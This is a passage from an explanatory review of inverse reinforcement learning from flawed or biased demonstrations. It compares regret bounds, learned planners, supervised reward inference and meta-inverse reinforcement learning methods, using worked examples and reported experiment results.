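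The experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one portal and otherwise walked to the goal as if there were none. The method received 100 runs from each demonstrator and a bound of 0.1 for everyone. The recovered reward had a suboptimality of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. Maximum entropy barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the average behaviour of demonstrators who ignored almost every shortcut. When each new demonstrator instead knew all the earlier portals plus one more, suboptimality fell from 0.428 to 0.002 for the method and from 0.594 to 0.330 for maximum entropy.

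Suboptimality here is how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible return under the recovered reward. A constant reward would score a perfect 0, so a low figure doesn't guarantee that a learner using the recovered reward would find the shortcuts. The selection rule excludes constant rewards, but measuring the learner's regret under the true reward would have been a stronger test.

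The other experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, this win rate was 0.702 for Kim and colleagues' method and 0.323 for maximum entropy, where chance would give 0.5. The win rate for Kim and colleagues' method rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five.

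It is hard to say how much of this came from the bounds, because maximum entropy lacked the baseline used in this experiment. That baseline was a solution with "unknown" in place of every tool, so it contained exactly the demonstrators' mistakes. Subtracting it from the demonstrations cancels those mistakes and leaves the correct calls.

### Who supplies the rankings and bounds

This moves the difficulty to whoever judges the demonstrations, because stating how far someone falls short of the best possible return seems to require knowing the reward that the observer is trying to infer. Kim and colleagues list this as a limitation. If the bounds are unknown, they suggest tuning them, starting with mild values and lowering them gradually while watching validation performance and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints.

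Validation performance helps only if the observer can already measure success on some examples. The constraints are a weak check, because a constant reward satisfies every bound, even a wrong one. If the observer mistakenly states that the demonstrator who overlooks box a loses nothing, the observer finds no contradiction and concludes that all three boxes are worth the same.

Rankings are easier to provide, since someone who can't lift a crate can still see which attempt moved it closest to the shelf. The crowdworkers' rankings were useful even with many errors. The order in which a learner produced its attempts can also serve as a ranking if the learner is improving. Brown and colleagues used rankings of this kind and got results comparable to those from true rankings in most of their robot tests.

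But a ranker who shares the demonstrator's misconception will repeat it. A person who overlooks box a while picking can correct the mistake when ranking if they see every box's contents on the recording. A person who wrongly believes a is empty will rank sessions with more picks of b higher, and T-REX will learn that b is best. Bounds on regret are easier to obtain when the same people also perform tasks with known rewards, because an observer can measure their regret on those tasks directly. The observer must then assume they will do about as well on the new task.

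## Meta-learning to infer the intended task from flawed demonstrations

Tasks with known rewards show both how much return a demonstrator loses and how the demonstrator's behaviour varies with the reward. In this form of meta-learning, a learner that has trained on enough of these tasks can infer the unknown reward of another task from a small amount of behaviour.

Suppose an experimenter runs thousands of sessions of ten picks each with the demonstrator who overlooks box a in 60 per cent of trials. The boxes hold known rewards of (2, 1, 0) in half of the sessions and (1, 2, 0) in the other half. In a new session where the experimenter doesn't know the rewards, the demonstrator picks a three times, b five times and c twice. Assuming noisy rationality, the experimenter would favour (1, 2, 0) by 7.4 to 1. But in about 90 per cent of the earlier sessions with the same picks, the rewards were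 (2, 1, 0). This demonstrator averages 2.7 picks of a per session when a is best and only 1.0 when b is best, so three picks of a are strong evidence that a is best. From the earlier sessions, the experimenter can correctly infer that (2, 1, 0) is more likely without knowing that the demonstrator overlooks a.

The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the known rewards provide information that behaviour alone doesn't. Looking up an identical record works only in tiny tasks, so in larger ones the learner needs a model that generalises. It can learn a model of how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour and invert it to infer the reward, or it can learn to predict the reward directly from the behaviour.

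### Learning what a demonstrator falsely believes

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine learned a model of demonstrators who plan well but make mistakes because they have false beliefs about what their actions do. For instance, someone who ignores inertia steers in a way that would work without it, and so overshoots.

Recording what happens after each action reveals the real transition probabilities, not the ones the demonstrator believes in. Reddy and colleagues therefore work backwards from the choices. They assume that the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with β = 1, but plans with believed transition probabilities T. For each training task i with known reward rᵢ, they fit a separate set of soft Q-values Qᵢ, while a single T serves all the tasks. They look for the Q-values and beliefs that minimise

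−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) (rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′))]²

The first term is small when the demonstrated actions are probable. The second penalises Q-values that break the soft Bellman equation under the believed dynamics, and ρ sets the size of the penalty.

One training task is not enough to infer a demonstrator's beliefs about what its actions do. If the only task is to reach a certain target, any behavior is consistent with the belief that every action leads straight there. A second task with a different target rules out this explanation, because the demonstrator's beliefs have to be the same in both tasks.

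An appendix to *Where Do You Think You're Going?* describes a test on a 7 by 7 grid, with each of the 49 squares as the target of one task. The simulated user had mixed up the controls, so that "left" might move them down. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the method could infer the mix-up. It did so more accurately with more training tasks, and much more easily when the mix-up was the same on every square.

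The researchers then used the learned beliefs to infer unknown rewards on the grid. Maximum causal entropy fitting recovered accurate rewards with the learned beliefs but not with the real dynamics. An alternative method that inferred beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than fitting with the learned beliefs.

Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander. Each person played five games for each of nine landing sites, which served as the known tasks. The players tended to crash as if they underestimated gravity, and the beliefs fitted to their play were of a slower game with weaker forces. Reddy and colleagues used these beliefs to build an assistant that works out where the player expects an action to lead, then takes the action that actually leads there. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

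Each player's assistant used beliefs fitted to earlier players, and the player's own games later gave the same fit. So people shared a misconception, at least in this game, and data from some players, collected with a known reward, helped to interpret the behaviour of others. The study is weaker evidence that the fitted beliefs were accurate, because the assistant cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The researchers also did not use the players' games to infer an unknown reward.

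### Learning the whole planner

An observer may not know whether a demonstrator's errors come from false beliefs or from something else. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planning method without specifying its flaws in advance. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. On a grid, each round updates every square's value from the squares around it, using learned weights. After ten rounds, the network outputs a probability for each action on each square. These probabilities change smoothly with both the weights and the reward, so gradient descent can adjust either one to better match the demonstrator's policy.

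Their first algorithm uses tasks with known rewards:

1. Keep the rewards fixed, and adjust the weights until the network reproduces the demonstrator's policies.
2. Keep the weights fixed. For each task with an unknown reward, adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's.

Their second algorithm has no known rewards and assumes instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal:

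1. Generate random grids and rewards, and compute the optimal policies for them.
2. Train the network to reproduce those policies.
3. Keep the weights fixed, and make a first estimate of the rewards behind the demonstrator's policies.
4. Starting from these weights and rewards, adjust both together.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on random 14 by 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. They simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones: naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners. They simulated each with and without noisy choices. For each demonstrator they supplied 8,000 complete policies. The first algorithm trained on 7,000 of them with their rewards and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

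For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational planner, then inferred rewards without adapting the network to the demonstrator. They also tried an exact planner that assumes the demonstrator is optimal. The table gives the return from planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible return.

| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All |
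|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality, network planner | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume noisy rationality, network planner | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learn the planner without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Assume optimality, exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner from known rewards gave the best overall average, but its whole advantage over assuming the demonstrators were optimal came from the noisy ones. Without noise, the learned planner scored no better, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a biased demonstrator usually still reaches the best square. An observer who has found that square can plan a better route to it than the demonstrator took.

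The known rewards helped a great deal when demonstrators were both noisy and biased. For the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, the learned planner scored about 99, while neither fixed assumption scored above 78.

The second algorithm depends heavily on its starting point. When the researchers skipped the first three steps and fitted the planner and rewards together from scratch, the average score fell to 2.6. Yet on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions 72 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the first algorithm. A planner and a reward fitted together can therefore predict actions well, even in changed surroundings, when the reward itself is useless.

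#### The price of an approximate planner

For the optimal demonstrator, the first algorithm scored 86.9 and the exact planner 98.1. The network only approximates planning, and its small planning errors become errors in the inferred reward. The exact planner also did better than the first algorithm on all five biased demonstrators without noise, although it wrongly assumed they were optimal. On the overconfident demonstrator, for example, it scored 97.5 against 82.1.

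Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner can beat assuming the wrong one, but they judged that the loss from approximate planning "dwarfed" this benefit, and they recommended a middle ground between learned planners and known biases. Their averages suggest that the benefit and the loss were closer in size. The learned planner gained 9.8 points over the better fixed assumption, and approximation lost 11.2 points on the one demonstrator where they measured it. The obstacle was the network's planning more than the use of known rewards, which makes it attractive to leave the planner out.

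### Predicting the reward directly

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use ordinary supervised learning to train a network that takes demonstrations as input and outputs rewards. They prepared the latest version of the paper for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026.

The method has two parts. The task encoder, f, takes a set of demonstrations of one task. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, turns each demonstration into 100 numbers. A second network, for which the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, combines them into 256 numbers that summarise the task. The reward predictor, g, takes this summary and a state and outputs the state's reward. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

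[g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − r(s)]²

over the training tasks and their labelled states, where τ₁ to τ_N are the demonstrations and r(s) is the true reward. Each update uses 16 tasks. It draws some demonstrations from each, encodes them, predicts the rewards of the labelled states, and changes the weights to reduce the error. On a new task the encoder processes the demonstrations once, and a reinforcement learner then trains on the predicted rewards.

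Each training task therefore needs some demonstrations and a list of states labelled with their rewards. The demonstrations record the sequence of states but not the demonstrator's actions. The labelled states don't have to come from the demonstrations, and it is often better if they don't, because they should cover the states the new learner will visit, which a flawed demonstrator may never have reached.

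In the box example, suppose a record shows three picks of a, five of b and two of c. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is each box's average reward over all training sessions with that record, which is 1.90 for a, 1.10 for b and 0 for c. This average is the posterior mean, obtained here from the training data rather than from an assumed demonstrator model.

#### Why the method approaches the best possible answer

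Schwarzer and colleagues proved that their method is asymptotically Bayes-optimal. In other words, as the number of training tasks grows, its policies approach the highest average return that any method could achieve from the same demonstrations. The proof has three steps:

1. **The rewards converge.** With enough training tasks, the average error on the training data is close to the expected error for every setting of the weights at once. The best-fitting weights therefore approach weights that predict the posterior mean. A smoothness condition on the network extends this to every state and every set of demonstrations that can occur.
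2. **The mean is enough.** Schwarzer and colleagues extend Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about optimising the posterior mean reward from finite to continuous tasks.
3. **The policies converge.** If every predicted reward is within δ of the posterior mean, the resulting policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9 and a δ of 0.01, that is 0.2.

The proof requires bounded returns and compact sets of states, actions and network weights, which roughly means that none of these sets extends to infinity. The prediction must also be smooth, so that a small change in the state or the demonstrations changes it only slightly, within a limit that holds for all weights. The network must be able to represent the posterior mean, and training must find the weights with the lowest error. The labelled states must cover every state the learner can reach, and the new task and its demonstrations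 must come from the same distribution as the training ones.

Under these conditions, the guarantee holds however irrational the demonstrator is, but only relative to what the demonstrations reveal. If a demonstrator's behaviour has nothing to do with the reward, the best policy is the one that does best on average across the training tasks. The theorem also gives no sufficient number of tasks, and in practice nobody can check that training has found the best weights.

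#### The grid benchmark again

Schwarzer and colleagues reran Shah and colleagues' benchmark with a version of their own method adapted to grids. The network takes the demonstrator's action probabilities on every square, along with the walls and coordinates, and outputs a reward for every square. They trained it on 5,000 tasks with known rewards and used another 2,000 to choose the best version. In 30 trials, it came close to the maximum score for all 12 demonstrators, and on average it matched or beat the learned planner for each one.

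They conjecture that the direct method wins because it doesn't have to learn a planner and then invert it. Training the network to output rewards may also have helped, because it teaches the network what rewards on these grids usually look like, including that only seven squares have one. Shah and colleagues' algorithm adjusted each new reward map without any preference for typical ones.

### Learning from gestures

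The main experiments used a simulated robot arm from a benchmark called Meta-World. In the reach task, the arm has to move its gripper to a hidden goal. In the pick-place task, it has to carry an object there. Scripted demonstrators showed the goal badly, in various ways:

- Noisy demonstrators headed for the goal, but at each step they might head for a random place instead.
- Misdirected demonstrators went straight to the wrong position, which in the extreme case was the goal's mirror image.
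- "Hard" demonstrators started from a random position and drew a circle around the goal's mirror image.
- Gesturing demonstrators, on pick-place tasks, reached towards the goal and never picked anything up.

The score is the average, over all steps, of 1 minus the distance to the goal, where distance is measured as a fraction of the starting distance. Even a good policy scores less than 1 because it takes time to reach the goal.

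The method scored 0.822 on pick-place from gestures alone, compared with 0.903 for a learner trained on the true reward. The 0.822 score has a standard error of 0.051, so some of the gap may be due to chance. Behaviour cloning and the adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL scored about zero, because a learner that copies a gesture never moves the object.

The gesture indicates only where the object should go. The network has already learned that the robot should grasp the object and carry it, because all the training tasks reward this. It could not infer from a gesture that someone wanted the object crushed or left alone, because no training task rewarded either.

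With hard demonstrators, the method scored 0.93 on reach tasks, compared to 0.96 with the true reward. The imitation methods scored between −0.93 and −1.81, so on average their grippers ended further from the goal than they started. These methods had no tasks with known rewards to learn from, so the comparison shows what goes wrong when a learner treats bad demonstrations as correct, but is weaker evidence of which algorithm is better.

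The method corrected consistent errors more easily than random ones, whereas an observer who assumes noisy rationality finds random errors easier to correct. Once the method has learned from the training tasks that a demonstrator always goes to the mirror image of the goal, it can determine the goal exactly from a single demonstration. Random errors destroy information that training cannot restore. Even so, the method performed well from one demonstration in which the arm had an 87 per cent chance of heading somewhere random at each step.

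### What the known rewards cost

In the standard experiments, the network trained on 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states for each, or 128,000 demonstrations and 12.8 million labels in total. This much data is easy to get from a simulator but not from people, so Schwarzer and colleagues measured how the score changes with less data, using the hard demonstrators.

| Training tasks | Reach, 100 labels per task | Reach, 1,000 | Reach, 10,000 | Pick-place, 100 labels per task | Pick-place, 1,000 | Pick-place, 10,000 |
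|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

For reach tasks, people could collect the smaller datasets by hand. For pick-place, a dataset of 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each gave a score of 0.02, which means the learner barely moved the object towards the goal. The pick-place scores have standard errors of up to 0.09, so small differences between them mean little.

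Spreading a fixed number of labels over more tasks works better. On reach tasks, 128,000 labels over 1,280 tasks gave 0.86, while 800,000 labels over 80 tasks gave 0.81. This fits the theorem, which requires the number of tasks to grow but not the number of labels per task.

Stronger assumptions about the demonstrator reduce the amount of data needed. Reddy and colleagues needed only 45 games from each Lunar Lander player because they were looking for a single kind of error, and one number, the game speed, explained most of it. Shah and colleagues, who assumed that the demonstrator used some kind of planning, trained on 7,000 complete policies. Schwarzer and colleagues assumed nothing about how the demonstrator chooses actions, so their method has to learn this entirely from data.

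Labelling a state also requires knowing its true reward. The researchers could label any state in these experiments because they wrote the reward function. No such function exists when a person demonstrates how to tidy a kitchen. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating rewards from occasional ratings, preferences or facial expressions, but they leave this to later work. These estimates would reintroduce flawed human judgement through the training labels.

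In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including failed attempts. Schwarzer and colleagues place such models in a different category because the training labels, such as how far along the task the robot is, come from the demonstrations themselves. Those labels don't teach a network what someone wants when the demonstration is misleading.

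#### Other things to predict

The same approach works with labels other than rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues trained one variant to predict the coordinates of the goal and another to predict the best action in each state. With the full data, both did about as well as predicting rewards, scoring 0.790 and 0.791 from gestures. Both also needed much less data than reward prediction. On pick-place with 80 tasks, predicting the goal scored 0.764, and predicting actions from 100 labelled states per task scored 0.702, while predicting rewards had scored 0.02.

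These variants have drawbacks too. Labelling the best action requires someone who already knows which robot movements accomplish the task, and the learner can't become better than those labels. The predicted actions, like a clone's, are wrong if the robot or its surroundings change. Predicting the goal makes sense only if a few numbers can describe it, and in the experiment a scripted expert then carried out the task.

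### Rewards that a learner can exploit

The data needs differ because of how the learner uses the predictions. A small error in a predicted action makes the action slightly worse, but a small error in a predicted reward can change which policy scores highest. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring policies, including those that score highly only because of such errors.

Schwarzer and colleagues traced most of their failures to gaps in the labelled states. Where labels were sparse, the network's estimates were sometimes too high, and the learner settled at one of these false peaks and never reached the goal. The theorem requires labels everywhere the learner can go, but a real dataset can only approximate this.

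Pick-place was especially vulnerable because its reward combines a large bonus when the object reaches the goal with much smaller rewards for approaching and grasping it, and the network was too small to fit both well. Fitting the bonus reduced the squared error most, so the network fit the smaller rewards poorly, and the learner often failed even to grasp the object. The researchers gradually raised the share of pick-place states in the training data from 5 to 20 per cent so that the network would fit the early stages better. They could do this because they knew the true reward and could see which part the network was missing. The sudden bonus also violates the theorem's assumption that the reward changes continuously from state to state.

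Keeping a learner close to the demonstrations, the usual safeguard, does not help when the demonstrations circle the wrong place. Schwarzer and colleagues propose keeping the learner near the labelled states instead, or collecting new labels for the states it visits and retraining. The second proposal resembles DAGGER, except that a person would score the new states instead of naming the right actions.

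### When the demonstrator changes

All these methods rely on the demonstrator making the same kinds of mistake on the new task as in training. Suppose somebody puts a lamp above box a, so that the demonstrator no longer overlooks it, and the new rewards are (1, 2, 0). In 1,000 picks the demonstrator takes a about 245 times, b 665 times and c 90 times. Before the lamp, the demonstrator would have taken a only about 98 times with these rewards. An experimenter who relies on the earlier sessions would still correct for overlooking, and so would be almost certain that a is best when b is.

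People's behavior changes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Reddy and colleagues, like others who estimate human suboptimality, assume a person's policy stays fixed.

Reddy and colleagues thought this was reasonable for people who have some practice with a system but still find it hard to control. It is less reasonable for beginners, whose early mistakes would be a poor guide to their later ones.

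Differences among demonstrators are less of a problem than a change in the mix of demonstrators after training. Schwarzer and colleagues' theorem allows the training data to come from people with different faults, as long as the new demonstrator comes from the same mix. The learner then has to infer both the task and the type of demonstrator, so it may need more demonstrations. The robot experiments didn't test this, since each used only one type of scripted demonstrator.

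Work on a related problem offers some evidence that practice on known tasks carries over to different ones. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained language models in simulated lessons, where a model could ask for a teacher's feedback and use it to solve a problem. Practice on mathematics made the models better at using feedback on programming problems, and vice versa. Although all the training problems were fully specified, the models also improved on tasks where crucial information emerged over several turns. They answered too early less often and were more likely to ask for the information they needed. A demonstrator who overlooks a box can't answer a question about it, but could look again.

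## How inverse reinforcement learning and meta-learning relate

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering an unknown reward from behaviour, while meta-learning is a way to learn new tasks efficiently from experience of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore use meta-learning to do inverse reinforcement learning, and Bayes' rule shows which part of the inference the earlier tasks supply:

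P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

D stands for the demonstrations and R for a reward function. The demonstrator model is the likelihood, P(D | R), which is the probability that the demonstrator would produce D if the reward were R. The prior, P(R), is how common R is among tasks of the same kind.

In classical inverse reinforcement learning, researchers specify the likelihood by hand, for example as noisy rationality, and usually pair it with a flat or very simple prior. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning also uses a hand-specified likelihood but learns the prior from demonstrations of many related tasks. Planner learning (Shah and colleagues) uses tasks with known rewards to learn the likelihood. Supervised inference (Schwarzer and colleagues) uses the same kind of tasks to learn the posterior mean directly, without separating the prior from the likelihood.

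Planner learning, supervised inference and meta-inverse reinforcement learning all count as meta-learning, since each trains a model on many tasks. The first two use the true rewards of those tasks, but meta-inverse reinforcement learning normally has only the demonstrations, which limits what it can correct.

### Learning the prior

A good prior reduces the number of demonstrations needed to infer a reward. Suppose an observer knows from earlier tasks that the boxes hold either (2, 1, 0) or (1, 2, 0), and the demonstrator notices every box. After 11 picks, the evidence typically favours the right answer by about 100 to 1. An observer who allows any reward would estimate from the same picks that a is worth 1 more than b, but with a standard error of about 0.7. A good prior reduces the data needed even more when the reward is a neural network that takes images as input, because many networks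 fit any small set of demonstrations.

#### A starting point for the reward network

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, store the prior in the initial weights θ of a reward network. Their algorithm, MandRIL, repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training task and split its demonstrations into two groups.
2. Starting from θ, take one step of maximum entropy fitting on the first group. This gives adapted weights φ = θ − α∇L₁(θ), where α is the step size and L₁ is minus the log-likelihood of that group.
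3. Compute L₂(φ), which measures how improbable the second group is under the adapted reward.
4. Change θ to reduce L₂(φ), averaged over a batch of tasks.

MandRIL learns a θ from which a little fitting leads to a good reward for whichever task the demonstrations came from, so θ need not be a good reward for any task itself. The fourth step takes a lot of computation because the algorithm must calculate how the demonstrator's expected visits to each state would change as the reward changes. MandRIL therefore suits environments small enough to list every state, even though the reward network can take images as input.

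The starting weights θ act as a prior because a short run of fitting can't move far from them. If the log-likelihood is quadratic in the weights, stopping early gives the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a coarse approximation for deep networks.

MandRIL was tested on maps seen from above. Each task used three of 100 object images, one as the goal and two as obstacles, and the demonstrator also preferred some types of terrain to others, such as dirt to grass. The learner was given demonstrations on one map and scored on another with the same objects rearranged, so memorising a path didn't help. MandRIL did well with fewer than 10 demonstrations, even with images that weren't in its training data. A network trained from scratch needed about 20 to do as well.

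In a second test, MandRIL's reward network took first-person views of simulated houses as input. It was trained on 1,004 tasks and then given five demonstrations of each new one. On tasks that involved moving an object, its rewards led to success 52.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for a network trained from scratch. Ordinary pretraining, which fits one reward to all the training tasks and then adjusts it for the new one, did worse than no pretraining, at 37.3 per cent. On simpler tasks of walking to a place, MandRIL and training from scratch differed by only about three percentage points.

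#### A hidden variable for the task

MandRIL needs training demonstrations grouped by task, whereas *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) introduced PEMIRL, which learns from ungrouped demonstrations. PEMIRL represents the task as a hidden variable m, a short list of numbers, and trains three networks. An inference network q(m | τ) estimates m from a demonstration τ, a reward network f(s, a, m) scores state-action pairs for that task, and a policy π(a | s, m) is trained on that reward.

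The training method is AIRL with m as an extra input. On its own, this would allow the reward network to ignore m and learn one average reward for all the tasks. To prevent that, Yu and colleagues add the mutual information between m and the trajectories that the reward produces:

I(m; τ) = E[log p(m | τ) − log p(m)]

This measures how much a trajectory reveals about the task, and it is zero if the reward ignores m. Nobody can compute p(m | τ) exactly, so they replace it with q and drop log p(m), which is constant on average. The networks then maximise

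−E[KL(p_demo(τ | m) ‖ p_f(τ | m))] + E[log q(m | τ)]

The first term is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrators' trajectories and those that f predicts, so it is higher when they match closely. For the second term, the algorithm infers m from a demonstration, runs the policy with that m, and checks whether q can recover m from the resulting trajectory. Training adjusts both the reward and the inference network to make m easier to recover.

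After one demonstration of a new goal in a maze, PEMIRL's policy scored −7.4, compared with −5.2 for an expert and −51.4 for random behaviour. A policy trained by direct imitation, with the same kind of inference network, did slightly better at −6.7. So learning a reward gave no advantage while the maze stayed the same.

When the researchers moved the maze's barrier to the other side, the imitation policy's score fell to −28.6 because the policy still headed for the old gap. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward did better, scoring −9.0 against −5.4 for an expert. Like AIRL, PEMIRL also separates a potential-shaping term from its reward, which helps the reward carry over to a changed environment. In separate runs on the altered maze, removing the mutual-information term lowered the score from −14.1 to −39.2.

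*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the hidden variable to models of very large populations of interacting agents. The method still gets all its supervision from the demonstrations.

#### Learning a policy for each context

In *SMILe*, Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) also train adversarially on many tasks, but for a new task their method returns a policy without a separate reward. They argue that the main strength of maximum entropy methods is matching the states and actions the expert visits, more than recovering a reward.

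In one test, a simulated runner had to match the speed in a demonstration, which ranged from 0.05 to 2.95. With four demonstrations per training task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, while a cloned policy with the same architecture missed it by 0.93. In another test, a four-legged robot was given two lists of four numbers and had to classify them by walking to one of two places. Only the demonstrations showed the rule. SMILe's robot classified 68 per cent correctly and the clone 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance.

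#### What practice costs

Learning a prior this way usually requires the environments of the training tasks as well as the demonstrations. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that someone may have recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms but no way to recreate the rooms. Their method, MPG, practises only in the environment of the new task. It rewards the learner with

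d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

where d is the probability that the action fits the demonstrated task, judged by a network trained on demonstrations of related tasks, and p estimates how far a state is from the demonstrated ones. With a discount factor close to 1 and a fixed p, the second part is potential shaping, so it guides a lost learner back without changing the task much.

Across nine navigation and manipulation tasks, MPG succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time, GAIL 35.9 per cent and PEMIRL 11.0 per cent. Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's result to having to practise on many tasks within a fixed training budget. The comparison puts PEMIRL at a disadvantage because it can reuse that training for every new task, but each test here had a single target.

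A model trained for other purposes can also supply the prior. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) gives a vision-language model one to three demonstrations and prompts it to propose short programs that describe the goal, such as putting the utensils in the pot upright in order of size. A hand-written likelihood scores each program, applying noisy rationality both to the demonstrator's choice of plan and to the movements that carry it out. The model uses the scores to propose better programs. The method raised success rates by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with systems that use a vision-language model to plan without the scoring.

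### Why a learned prior saves data but does not correct bias

Suppose an observer has learned a prior that favours the correct reward, (2, 1, 0), over (1, 2, 0) by 1,000 to 1, but still assumes the demonstrator is noisily rational. The demonstrator overlooks box a in 60 per cent of trials, and so picks b 53.7 per cent of the time and a 26.6 per cent. Each pick of b multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward by e, and each pick of a divides them by e. The log odds therefore shift towards the wrong reward by 0.27 per pick on average, and about 26 picks cancel the prior.

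The prior in meta-inverse reinforcement learning is likely to be worse than that, because the learner builds it using the same likelihood. Suppose the true rewards are (2, 1, 0) in half of the training tasks and (1, 2, 0) in the other half. Noisy rationality fits (0.30, 1, 0) to the first half and (−0.09, 2, 0) to the second. Box b has the highest fitted reward in both, so the learned prior contains no task in which a is best.

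A prior can still help with random errors in a short record, since it makes unusual rewards improbable. The published experiments don't test such a prior on biased demonstrators. Xu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations follow the maximum entropy model, and Yu and colleagues generated theirs with experts trained on the true rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues likewise conclude from their comparison of methods that meta-inverse reinforcement learning handles suboptimal behaviour only if the observer already knows what form it takes.

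### Learning the likelihood: the three boxes corrected

Now suppose the learner has trained on demonstrators who notice box a 40 per cent of the time, in tasks with many different known rewards. With enough training, it can learn the correct likelihood. Write A, B and C for exp(reward) of the three boxes. Then

share of a = 0.4 × A / (A + B + C)

and the shares of b and c are in the ratio B to C, whether or not the demonstrator notices a.

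On a new task with unknown rewards, the demonstrator's shares are 26.6, 53.7 and 19.7 per cent. The learner inverts the model as follows:

1. Divide the share of b by the share of c. The result is 2.72, whose log is 1, so b is worth 1 more than c. Setting c to 0 makes C = 1 and B = 2.72.
2. Divide the share of a by 0.4. The result, 66.5 per cent, is how often the demonstrator would take a if it always noticed it.
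3. Convert that to odds, 0.665 / 0.335 = 1.99, and multiply by B + C = 3.72. This gives A = 7.39, whose log is 2.

The recovered rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The learner picks *a* every time and earns 2 per pick, compared with 1.07 for copying the demonstrator and 1 for assuming noisy rationality.

#### The same inversion with a different demonstrator

Suppose the next demonstrator notices option *a* 60 per cent of the time. The true rewards are still 2, 1 and 0, but the demonstrator now chooses the three options 39.9, 43.9 and 16.2 per cent of the time. The learner has no information about this change and repeats the same steps.

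1. The ratio of b to c is still 2.72, so b is again worth 1 more than c.
2. Dividing the share of a by 0.4 gives 99.8 per cent.
3. The odds are about 467 to 1. Multiplying by 3.72 gives A = 1,735, whose log is about 7.5.

The learner therefore infers rewards of about 7.5, 1 and 0. This calculation assumes ample data and a flat prior. With only 1,000 picks, there is nearly an even chance that the demonstrator picks *a* at least 400 times, in which case no finite reward for *a* fits best.

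The ranking is still correct, so a learner that only has to choose a box loses nothing. But if opening box a carries a penalty of 5, the learner accepts the penalty for a box worth 2 and ends up 4 worse off than if it had taken box b. An error in the other direction can reverse the ranking. If the new demonstrator notices box a only 20 per cent of the time, the same steps give box a an estimated value of 0.62, below that of box b.

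The flat prior makes the first failure visible, because 7.5 is far outside the range of the training rewards. If the learner had allowed only (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), it would have picked the right one and given no sign that the demonstrator had changed. A supervised network may also hide the change by returning an ordinary-looking number, since it has learned what rewards usually look like. The likelihood also rules out some records altogether. A demonstrator who always notices option a takes it 66.5 per cent of the time, which is impossible in a long record under the learned model.

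An ordinary request can change what a demonstrator pays attention to. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks people for extra demonstrations and tells them which neglected features to attend to, so their attention differs between the first and second sets. Instead of pooling both sets under one model, the method gives each feature its own β, high for the features the robot asked about and low for the rest.

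#### Learning only a few numbers

A likelihood can also have a hand-written form with a few adjustable parameters. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* uses one for simulated drivers, with separate weights for how readily the driver attends to each of ice, traffic cones and parked cars. In one test, the researchers generated 100 trajectories from a driver who tended to ignore ice and fitted all three weights together. Such a model needs far less data than a neural planner, and its fitted weights show which bias is present, but it can only represent biases that were written into it.

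### How known rewards get round the impossibility result

Behaviour alone can't determine the likelihood, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, but tasks with known rewards provide evidence about it.

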